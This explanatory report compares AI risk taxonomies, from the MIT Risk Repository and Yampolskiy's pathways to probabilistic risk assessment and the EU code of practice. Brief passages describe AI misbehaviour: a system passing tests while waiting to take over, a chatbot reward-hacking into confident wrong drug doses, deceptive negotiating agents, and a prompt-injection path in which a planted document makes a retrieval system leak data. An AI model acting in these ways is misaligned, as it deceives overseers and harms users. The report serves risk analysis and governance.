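In April 2024 the team searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for work that proposed a classification of AI risks. Adding articles found through citations and experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the titles, and software used their decisions to rank the remaining ones by likely relevance. The reviewers stopped when they were no longer finding relevant work, which left 9,343 titles unread. This process gave 43 frameworks, and later recommendations added 31.

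The collection includes the schemes from Shelby, Abercrombie, Hendrycks, Chin and their colleagues, and the one from Critch and Russell. The team left out work in languages other than English and lists covering a single sector or tool. After registering their plan, they also excluded documents that focus on one category of risk, on sources of risk, or on methods of assessing it. This may have removed some purely source-centered work.

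A "risk" in the database is any category or subcategory that a framework lists. "Privacy risks" can be one entry and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. DeepMind's taxonomy of language model harms appears three times because the 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers each count as a framework. Many of the 1,725 entries therefore overlap, and the number of distinct ways AI could do damage is much smaller.

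### Two kinds of framework

Slattery and colleagues had hoped to build one common classification but could not merge the frameworks. Some were "causal" and described how, when or why a risk might arise. Others were "domain" frameworks, which listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Specific harms often did not fit in a causal framework, and the causal categories were too broad to be much use alone.

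Critch and Russell's Type 3, harm that turns out worse than its creators expected, could include a privacy leak, a flawed medical program or an email helper that makes people anxious. Conversely, a heading such as "privacy" could belong under any of their six types, depending on who expected what.

The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified each risk in both when its description was detailed enough. For each taxonomy, they started with the most suitable existing classification, then repeatedly sorted a sample of risks with it and changed it where risks didn't fit, until the categories were stable.

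### From Yampolskiy's pathways to entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy grew out of an older and simpler scheme. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asks how an AI system might become dangerous and distinguishes four causes:

- *On purpose.* Someone builds a weapon or a virus, or corrupts a safe system. A hacker who flips one sign in the goal of a system for curing cancer could make it maximise the number of cases.
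- *By mistake.* The designers leave a bug or choose the wrong goal.
- *Environment.* A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware, or people extract an unfriendly AI from an extraterrestrial signal.
- *Independently.* The system improves itself until it pursues its own goals. It may pass every test for years while it waits to take over.

Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways. Yampolskiy considered deliberate design the most important and the hardest to defend against, and admitted that most problems could fit several categories.

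The MIT team changed this scheme a good deal. Their coders, the people who assigned categories to risks, found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. They replaced it with "actor", and then with "entity" after an adviser objected that a gun can kill people without being an actor. The environment lost its own category and became part of "other". The result has three variables:

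| Variable | Values and their share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Three variables with three values each allow 27 combinations. The most common combination, a human acting intentionally after deployment, accounts for 18 percent of the risks. The second most common, an AI system causing a risk unintentionally after deployment, accounts for 14 percent.

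The definition of "intentional" requires only that the outcome was expected, so a company that automates its call centre and expects to dismiss the staff causes their unemployment intentionally, even if it regrets this.

The coders also followed each author's wording and tried not to add their own view of the cause. They would code the entity as human if an author wrote that developers chose poor training data, but as AI if another wrote that a model gives biased answers, even if both had the same program in mind.

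### Risks that did not fit the list of harms

The team based the domain taxonomy on the 2022 version of DeepMind's list. One author tried sorting 100 risks with it. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After sorting another 100 risks, the team added an entry for the welfare of AI systems. After sorting the remaining 577, it separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems with dangerous abilities.

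These rounds produced 23 subdomains. The 24th, multi-agent risks, is missing from the team's account of them, so it presumably came later. Comparing the final list with DeepMind's gives this division:

| Domain | Subdomains kept or adapted from DeepMind | Subdomains the team added | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance | None | 14% | 70% |
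| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | Loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | None | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
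| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Competitive dynamics; governance failure | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | None | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

Most of the eleven additions are things that lead to harm, such as a race between developers or a model that nobody can interpret. Only three (loss of a shared reality, loss of human agency and the mistreatment of AI systems) are clearly harms. DeepMind's list already had one area defined by cause, Malicious Uses, and the team needed more such categories to cover the rest of the literature.

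### Reading the cross-tabulation

The supplement to the article crosses the 24 subdomains with the causal variables. Each row covers the risks in one subdomain, and each cell gives the percentage of them with a particular entity and intent. Seven of the rows are:

| Subdomain | Human, intended | Human, unintended | Human, other | AI, intended | AI, unintended | AI, other | Other, intended | Other, unintended | Other, other |
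|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 2 | 8 | 2 | – | 64 | 7 | – | 6 | 10 |
| False or misleading information | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 55 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 77 | – | 4 | – | 1 | 5 | 5 | – | 8 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 2 | 38 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Loss of human agency | 7 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 35 |
| Power centralization | 35 | 19 | 15 | – | 6 | – | – | 8 | 17 |
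| AI pursuing its own goals | 1 | 4 | 3 | 51 | 6 | 17 | – | 4 | 14 |

Humans intentionally cause about 23 percent of all the risks, and AI systems unintentionally cause about 20 percent. Most rows differ a lot from these averages, but a difference is informative about the literature only if it doesn't follow from the definition of the subdomain.

The *fraud* row has 77 percent in one cell, the highest concentration of the seven rows, but this follows from the subdomain's definition. The subdomain belongs to a domain called "Malicious actors and misuse" and covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. The two other rows in that domain, disinformation and cyberattacks, have 68 and 75 percent in the same cell for the same reason.

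*False information* is almost as predictable. Its definition covers AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread falsehoods, and deliberate lies go under disinformation. Even so, about 9 percent of the entries count as intentional. There are only about five of these, but a strict reading of the definition would exclude them all.

The row for *AI pursuing its own goals* has 51 percent under "AI, intended", which again follows from the heading. Here "intended" refers to what the system intends, even though its developers did not want that outcome, whereas in a fraud it refers to the intent of a person who wants to cheat someone. The team first translated Yampolskiy's "independently" as unintentional. A reader who filters the database for intentional risks to find malicious people will therefore also find misaligned AI systems.

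*Unfair discrimination* is more informative. Its definition refers to unequal treatment "by AI", so, as expected, most entries have AI as the entity. But the definition leaves intent open, and only 2 percent of the entries are intentional. Authors evidently write little about people who use software to discriminate on purpose, such as an employer who picks a hiring program because it screens out older applicants. A regulator might want to know about that gap.

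In the *overreliance* row, the largest cell is "human, unintended", with 38 percent of the entries. Authors often describe people who trust a chatbot too much and come to harm. Only 2 percent of the entries are "human, intended", which would include a company deliberately making a companion chatbot hard to leave. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a warning is an obvious response to a user's mistake but not to a product that works as its makers planned.

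In the *power centralization* row, people are the entity in 69 percent of the entries, but the intent is split almost evenly between intentional, unintentional and other. The definition fits both a group that uses AI to take control of a country and a market in which the companies with the most computing power keep pulling ahead. Checks on insiders might stop the group, while competition law would be more useful against the companies.

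*Loss of human agency* is the most scattered row. Its largest cell, "other, other", has 35 percent, and no other cell has more than 15 percent. The definition covers both people handing decisions over to AI and AI systems making decisions that leave people with less control. Slattery and colleagues think such a pattern means either that authors disagree or that the risk is more complex than others.

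The table can't show which is right, because "other" has two meanings. It covers risks that arise from people and AI together, and risks described without saying whether people or AI cause them. The team's first draft had separate values for "both" and "unclear", but they dropped the distinction to simplify the scheme. Restoring it would show how much of that 35 percent comes from people and AI together and how much from unclear descriptions.

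The coding of dangerous capabilities, a row outside this selection, differs from the row's definition. The definition covers mass harm from capabilities such as skill at hacking or deception, whether through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures. But the coders attributed 90 percent of these entries to AI and 7 percent to people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same subdomains, places a harm under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, though the survey also says that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

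Timing adds less information than entity and intent. "After deployment" is the largest value in most rows, reaching 94 percent for fraud. Governance failure is the only subdomain in which "before deployment" is the largest, at 40 percent. The team acknowledges that the line between before and after is not very clear, because companies keep retraining models that are already in use.

### Misuse, accidents, misalignment and structure

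The Repository doesn't use misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk as values of its causal variables. It is still possible to look for the nearest cells. The following translation is an interpretation and does not come from Slattery and colleagues, though the percentages are sums of theirs:

| Source | Nearest cells | Share of all risks | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Human, intended | About 23% | Includes people who expect harm but don't want it |
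| Accident | AI, unintended; human, unintended | About 29% | Includes some of what Google DeepMind calls misalignment |
| Misalignment | AI, intended | 8 to 10% | Leaves out harmful behaviour that the system doesn't aim at |
| Structural risk | None | – | Spread over several cells |

Misuse fits best, but the cell for human, intentional risks also includes risks that aren't misuse. About 25 percent of the entries on inequality and worse jobs are classified as human and intentional, yet an employer who replaces staff with software isn't misusing it. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference", in which a company knows about a harm and accepts it, would also count as intentional.

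Whether a case is misalignment or an accident depends on how someone describes it. The chatbot that learned to guess at doses of methotrexate because confident answers earned better ratings acts intentionally if an author writes that it pursues high ratings, but unintentionally if the author writes that its training led to wrong answers. Google DeepMind's biased loan program is misalignment under the company's definition, but in the Repository it would probably be an unintended result of what an AI system does.

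The entity axis has no separate value for structural risk, only human, AI and other. In a race to release, humans make every decision, but replacing any one manager might change nothing. The coders put 65 percent of the entries on competitive dynamics under human, 25 percent under other and 10 percent under AI. The largest cell for this subdomain is "human, intended", with 38 percent, so on these two variables alone a race between companies resembles a milder case of fraud. Yampolskiy's "environment" would not have been much better, since it was meant for things like cosmic rays, not incentives.

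Structural causes appear on the other axis, mainly as the subdomains competitive dynamics and governance failure, and partly as multi-agent risks. They are easy to find there, but nobody can cross them with harms, because the coders gave each risk only one subdomain. A risk can be filed under competition or discrimination but not both, so readers can't use the database to find out how often authors blame competition for discriminatory software.

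The attack on 300 hospitals raises the same difficulty. If a paper focused on the gang, the repository would file the case under cyberattacks, as intentional harm by humans after deployment. If the paper focused on the hurried launch, the repository would file it under competitive dynamics. Neither entry would connect the race with the shutdown of the hospitals.

A separate field could fix this by recording whether incentives or interactions among many actors contributed to the risk, whatever the entity and intent. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that accidents and misuse can also have structural causes, which is a good reason to prefer such a field over a fourth value for entity.

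### What each framework covers

The supplement also shows which of the 24 subdomains each framework includes. The median is 8, and the range is from 1 to 20. For seven frameworks, the number of subdomains in each domain is:

| Framework | Discrimination (of 3) | Privacy and security (of 2) | Misinformation (of 2) | Malicious actors (of 3) | Human-computer interaction (of 2) | Socioeconomic (of 6) | System safety (of 6) | Total (of 24) |
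|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Shelby and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Critch and Russell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Chin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

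The three harm-centered lists have nothing under system safety, and the three schemes for catastrophes and society-wide harm have nothing under discrimination, privacy and security, or misinformation. Weidinger and Hendrycks share only three subdomains: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and power centralization. Together they cover 16 of the 24 subdomains.

Neither way of sorting has to miss half of the risks. The catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues lists risk sources and has the widest coverage of all 74 frameworks. DeepMind's 2023 paper stayed close to the company's earlier list and still covered 15 subdomains, including AI that pursues its own goals. Differences in scope probably explain most of the gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, and DeepMind's researchers had deliberately left out superintelligence.

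The score for DeepMind's 2022 list is also partly circular. The MIT team started from that list and added what it lacked, so the eleven subdomains missing from the list are the eleven the team added. Other frameworks were scored against categories that began as DeepMind's. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues made organizational risks one of their four sources, but no subdomain is specifically about carelessness at an AI laboratory. Governance failure covers inadequate regulation and oversight, and lack of robustness concerns the AI system.

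A framework can discuss a subject and still have a zero for it, because the coders extracted the framework's categories rather than everything in its text. For example, DeepMind's 2021 report describes the negotiating programs that learned to deceive but has no mark under system safety.

### How far to trust the counts

Only one person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where that seemed necessary. Reviewers checked each other when they selected the frameworks, and in a trial on 23 records they agreed on 21. But nobody has tested whether people outside the team would put the risks into the same categories, and Slattery and colleagues call for such a test.

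The closest thing to one comes from Rao and colleagues, who had a language model sort the Repository's risks into the seven domains before they used it on their own data. Its labels matched the coders' for 83 percent of the risks. If the model used each domain about as often as the coders did, about 17 percent would match by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be about 0.8. That is a good result, but it compares a model with people on seven broad domains. It is weak evidence about the 24 subdomains and no evidence about entity or intent, which are probably harder to code.

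Many of the disagreements were about risks that fit two domains. One entry covers AI-generated content that can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The coders had put it under discrimination, while the model put it under misinformation. Either choice is defensible, but a rule that allows only one domain per entry lowers the count for the other.

Two subdomain numbers also differ between versions of the data, which complicates combining them. In the article, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. On the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped.

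The counts also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Multi-agent risks make up 3 percent of the entries but appear in only 7 percent of the frameworks, while competitive dynamics makes up 1 percent of the entries and appears in 21 percent of the frameworks. The likely reason is that one framework covers only multi-agent risks and splits them into many headings. Some rows are also very small. AI welfare appears in two frameworks, and its percentages are all multiples of one third, which suggests the row contains only three entries.

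So the Repository's percentages describe what people have written about AI risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record how likely or severe the risks are, but some of their advice goes further than their data allow. They suggest that regulators could address the risks from human decisions with training requirements, and the 42 percent from AI systems with technical standards. This assumes that how a source document words a risk shows how to address it. Most entries on discrimination list AI as the entity causing the risk, but people choose the training data and decide whether to use the program, so rules for people may work at least as well.

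Risks with few entries can still be rated as severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, several of the same researchers asked experts in late 2025 to rate the 24 subdomains from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics, which accounts for 1 percent of the entries, scored 3.49 and tied for the highest rating. Overreliance, with about four times as many entries, ranked 20th. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 percent if nobody takes further measures. They counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

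These ratings are opinions, and they use the Repository's categories. An expert who gave competitive dynamics a high score was presumably thinking of what a race could cause, such as an accident with an untested model or a cyberattack. Those harms also belong to other subdomains, so adding up the 24 probabilities would count some catastrophes more than once.

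## Separating causes from effects and tracing the path between them

The MIT team put causes in one taxonomy and domains in another, but some of its domains are themselves causes. Gipiškis and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix to their catalog of risk sources, using the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations as their example.

The objection is fair, although the MIT team never promised a list of only harms. But anyone who wants to cross-classify causes and harms needs such a list, so Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of harms alone, along with a separate set of dimensions for describing risk sources.

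### One list of harms and five dimensions of causes

The list of harms has two parts. *Direct harms* come from what an AI system outputs or does and fall into four groups: system and operational harms, content safety harms, societal harms, and legal and rights-related harms. *Negative externalities* are indirect harms, including the exploitation of workers who make AI hardware, environmental damage from the energy that hardware uses, and conflict between countries that AI has made unequally powerful.

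The sources have five dimensions, which are meant to help people find suitable safety measures:

| Dimension | Values | A measure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional | Checking who the customers are, to stop deliberate misuse |
| Entity | Human, AI, a combination of the two | Human oversight, where the AI acts by itself |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | Monitoring for unexpected effects of whole systems |
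| Technical attributes | Capability, inadequacy | Better training data, where the model is inadequate |
| Stage | Before deployment, after deployment | Recalling a model that is already in use |

Three of these dimensions resemble MIT's entity, intent and timing. The entity dimension improves on MIT's version by giving "a combination of the two" its own value.

Gipiškis and colleagues want the values in each dimension to cover every case without overlapping, but they admit that one boundary, between ability and inability, is blurred. When a model makes something up, one person may see an ability to write fiction and another an inability to tell the truth.

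A bigger problem with the list of harms is that it still includes things that come before the harm, such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fraud. A cyberattack is an event that may hurt nobody if the target's defences hold. An autonomous weapon is an object, and the harm is the deaths and injuries it causes. Fraud is closer to a harm, since the victim loses money. But fraud differs from a bad investment because someone meant to deceive, and the scheme is supposed to list intent with the causes.

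The list has no general entry for injury or death. The methotrexate poisoning would probably have to go under "dangerous content", which describes the answer and not what happened to the patient.

One reason is that Gipiškis and colleagues define harm broadly, as a negative event or social development that involves damage or loss, so a successful cyberattack counts as a harm. They also took most of the direct harms from two existing lists, one of them compiled from government and company policies. Policy writers usually name the act they want to forbid, such as fraud, rather than the loss it causes.

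A list sorted strictly by harm would replace "cyberattacks" with entries such as injury, lost money and interrupted services. But a security team would then have to search all of those entries to find everything relevant to its work, so a "cyberattacks" heading can still be useful.

Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is "no obvious best way" to organise a long list of risk sources, and that completeness matters more than organisation. This priority suits their own checklist better than it would suit a table for counting incidents. Organisation can also help with completeness, because it is hard to see what is missing from an unsorted list. Critch and Russell built their list of society-wide harms as a tree for this reason.

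### The Flash Crash

The failure dynamics dimension comes from Normal Accident Theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems. In an isolated failure, the harm matches the fault. For example, a model that makes false statements misinforms its users. In a system failure, the harm matches no particular fault or comes from how the parts interact. Gipiškis and colleagues give the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as an example.

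Traders were already nervous that day about Europe's debt crisis when an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a US share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, puts their value at over $4 billion (Chilton, 2010). The firm left the sale to a program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that each minute, the program offered a number of contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

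High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). Buyers became scarce, first for the contracts and then for individual shares. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points.

At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, even though the firm's program kept selling for another six minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

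Gipiškis and colleagues say that each trading algorithm was working as intended. That is true of the selling program in the sense that it followed its instructions, but one could also call those instructions faulty because they ignored the price. Other explanations include deliberate market manipulation, which would make the crash partly intentional. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

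A table of AI risks could include the crash in one of its cells. The source would be humans and software acting unintentionally after deployment, and the harm would be financial loss. But a shopkeeper who loses money by following a chatbot's bad tax advice belongs in the same cell. The crash differs because it involved a loop, in which sales raised the trading volume and the higher volume led to more sales. The cell leaves out this loop, which an exchange would most want to know about. The five-second pause interrupted the selling without anyone having to work out who or what had caused it.

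### From hazard to consequence

Chin tries to keep both the labels and the steps. The labels come from Chin's seven dimensions. Besides intent, entity, reach and the number of agents, these include:

- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- *Linearity*: whether causes lead to effects in a simple sequence or through feedback and cascades.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

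Chin applies all seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks and then maps a pathway for each, from hazard to event to consequence. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities. ISO's term "risk source" might be better here, since a capable system isn't yet dangerous. The event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

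A flowchart shows the steps between cause and effect. AI systems become good at many tasks, so their use spreads. They displace people from jobs that still pay, and without wages people can't meet their basic needs. Chin notes that intervening at the beginning is hard because most people want capable AI. The better opportunities come later, in managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

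The pathway lets readers question one step at a time. For example, whether people who lose their jobs can still afford food depends on what their country does for people without work. A government could prevent that step without changing anything about AI, though people who live on public support might still lose influence in other ways. The seven labels for the same risk, such as "multi-agent" and "non-linear", don't suggest this remedy.

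The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Chin rates the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table.

The sequence of hazard, event and consequence suits some risks better than others. Chin finds no single triggering event for environmental damage, which builds up as data centres use energy. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an unstable international situation and the event could be anything, so the sequence provides little guidance.

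Each of Chin's pathways covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities. Chin offers the Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market was automated over years but collapsed within minutes. The timing fits, but the comparison is otherwise loose, since prices recovered the same afternoon and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their autonomy or their life.

### Working from both ends

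Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft use a more thorough method called probabilistic risk assessment. They divide a possible disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI.

Their pathways run from *source aspects* to *terminal aspects*. Source aspects are an AI system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and its affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Terminal aspects are the areas of life where the harm ends up. The PRA for AI project's web page, *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, lists 18 terminal aspects, six each for individuals, society and the biosphere, including people's bodies, privacy and economic opportunities. This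 list comes closer than the one from Gipiškis and colleagues to containing only things that can be harmed.

Between the two ends, assessors fill in the steps. One of the examples from Wisakanto and colleagues is an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents and can add documents to the store:

1. The source aspect is the system's ability to manage its own data.
2. This creates a hazard, because an attacker can slip in a document that contains hidden instructions.
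3. In an intermediate step, the system processes the document and stores it.
4. A "propagation operator", their term for whatever carries a risk onward, takes over. Here the system retrieves the instructions while answering a routine question and obeys them.
5. This leads to a second hazard, close to the harm: the system forwards sensitive data to an outsider.
6. The terminal aspect is individuals' privacy and security, and the harm is the breach of confidentiality.

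Assessors can build such a path in either direction, and each direction can turn up paths that the other misses. Working forward, they start with the system's ability to add documents and ask what could follow. They might find that the attacker could also plant false medical advice, which leads to a different harm. Working backward, they start with a breach of privacy and ask what could produce it. They might find that an employee could ask the system for the same data, with no planted document.

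The method separates causes from harms more cleanly than the earlier schemes, partly because it counts fewer things as causes. Every source aspect belongs to one AI system or its immediate surroundings. Attackers enter only at the second step, where Wisakanto and colleagues list "targeted misuse" among the propagation operators. A race between developers isn't a source aspect either, though it could enter indirectly, for example through the "release process", one of the affordances. To find out how much harm comes from competition, a reader would have to go through the written rationale for each path.

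To estimate how likely a path is, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps, each on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. In a simple misuse case:

*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused)

If these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Since nobody knows such numbers precisely, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, most of which cover a factor of ten or more, and a written reason for each choice.

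Assessors can then group the finished paths in a table, under headings such as "critical infrastructure failure" or "governance breakdown" or any others that a regulator prefers, while keeping the paths themselves. They couldn't reconstruct the paths from the table alone.

### Ten paths in nine cells

In the earlier medical chatbot example, the sources are a saboteur, blended training data and a rushed release. The hazards are a wrong dose on the screen and a leak of patients' conversations. The harms are poisoning, financial loss and loss of privacy.

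Five links lead from sources to hazards:

- The saboteur can make the chatbot give wrong doses.
- The saboteur can also make it pass on patients' conversations.
- The blended training data can lead to wrong doses, but not to a leak.
- The rushed release can let wrong doses through to patients.
- It can also leave the stored conversations unprotected.

Four links lead from hazards to harms. A wrong dose can poison a patient and can also cost them money through weeks of missed work. A leak takes away patients' privacy and can also cost them money if criminals blackmail them.

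The number of paths through a hazard is the number of sources that lead to it times the number of harms that follow from it. Three sources lead to a wrong dose and two harms follow, which makes six paths. Two sources lead to a leak and two harms follow, which makes four more, for a total of ten.

A table of sources and harms reduces them to this:

| | Poisoning | Financial loss | Loss of privacy |
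|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blended training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rushed release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ten paths fall into eight marked cells because two of them, financial loss from the saboteur and financial loss from the rushed release, each contain two paths, one through a wrong dose and one through a leak.

Now suppose the company installs a filter that blocks every wrong dose. This removes all six paths through that hazard. Poisoning and the financial losses from missed work stop, but the losses from blackmail continue.

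Nobody could work this out from the table. Imagine a second chatbot whose leaked conversations are useless to blackmailers, so a leak violates patients' privacy but doesn't lose them money. It has eight paths instead of ten, but its table has the same eight marked cells. The filter would end all the financial losses from the second chatbot, but not from the first.

Putting the number of paths in each cell would distinguish the two chatbots but wouldn't identify the hazards. Adding a third axis for hazards would identify them. When there is only one hazard between each source and harm, this would preserve every path, but the table would have 18 cells. Longer paths would need another axis for each additional step.

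The ten paths don't show whether causes must combine to produce a harm. For example, a rushed release lets a wrong dose through only if something else has made the dose wrong. Safety engineers can record this in a fault tree, which shows whether two causes are both necessary or either is enough. This matters because when both are necessary, removing either one prevents the harm.

### The price of detail

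An assessor can mark a cell knowing only that a source can lead to a harm, but tracing the ten paths means justifying each of the nine separate links they depend on. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method takes a lot of time and expertise, that assessors often have to rely on judgement, and that two assessments of the same system may give slightly different results.

The number of paths also grows quickly. If every source in the example could lead to every hazard, and every hazard to every harm, there would be 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths. Doubling all three lists would raise this to 144, while the table of sources and harms would grow from 9 cells to 36.

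Real assessments run into this problem early. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They get 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, then narrow these down by asking which are plausible, which have happened before and where AI would make the most difference. They call scenario selection in Wisakanto and colleagues' method "potentially overwhelming". Their own approach has so far produced nine cybersecurity models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

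Modelling only some of the paths to harm makes the work manageable but leaves out part of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Such an estimate can help a company choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because the danger may lie in a path that nobody modelled.

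Splitting an estimate into more steps doesn't always improve it. Murray and colleagues point out that small steps are easier to estimate and to compare with test results. But an expert who estimates whether a government's hackers could get into a network at all will allow for many ways in, including some that a detailed model would miss. When several experts estimate small steps separately, each may picture a different attack, so their combined estimate may not match any attack that could happen.

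The steps also affect each other. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Assuming independence can cause a large error. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of success and are independent, both succeed 1 percent of the time. If the second always succeeds when the first does, both succeed 10 percent of the time.

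Loops are harder still to represent. Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities, can show steps that depend on each other, but in their standard form the arrows can't lead back to an earlier step. To include the loop in the Flash Crash, a modeller would have to draw the market again for each moment or simulate the traders, and either would require many more assumptions.

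Murray and colleagues' method may not yet work for slow social changes. They don't claim that it works for diffuse risks with effects that cascade over time, and they give labour market disruption as an example. Such disruption is the central event in Chin's pathway to gradual loss of control. Chin's flowchart can still help a government decide where to intervene, but it can't yet provide a credible probability.

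Finally, paths are harder to compare than cells. Two teams that use the same table can compare their counts directly. If one team models a cyberattack as a fault tree and another as a Bayesian network, with different steps and assumptions, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or only about how to represent it. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless favour using several models. Two models may give very different figures for the expected damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and a company deciding which safeguard to build first may need only that ranking.

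## The European Union's code of practice: one legal text with both axes

The European Union combines both ways of sorting AI risks in one set of duties. Its AI Act puts extra requirements on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the full text with a statement by the drafting chairs, who assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

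Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission still publishes the July 2025 text of the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes, but the code's lists of risks have not changed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company should manage risks, not which risks to assess. The AI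 Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Separate lists of harms and sources

An appendix to the chapter contains one list of what may be harmed, three lists of sources, and a short list of risks that every signatory must assess:

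| List | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | 5 | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole |
| Model capabilities | 14 | Hacking, persuading or deceiving people, planning far ahead, evading human oversight |
| Model propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, making things up, colluding with other AI systems |
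| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, level of human oversight, malicious actors |
| Specified risks | 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

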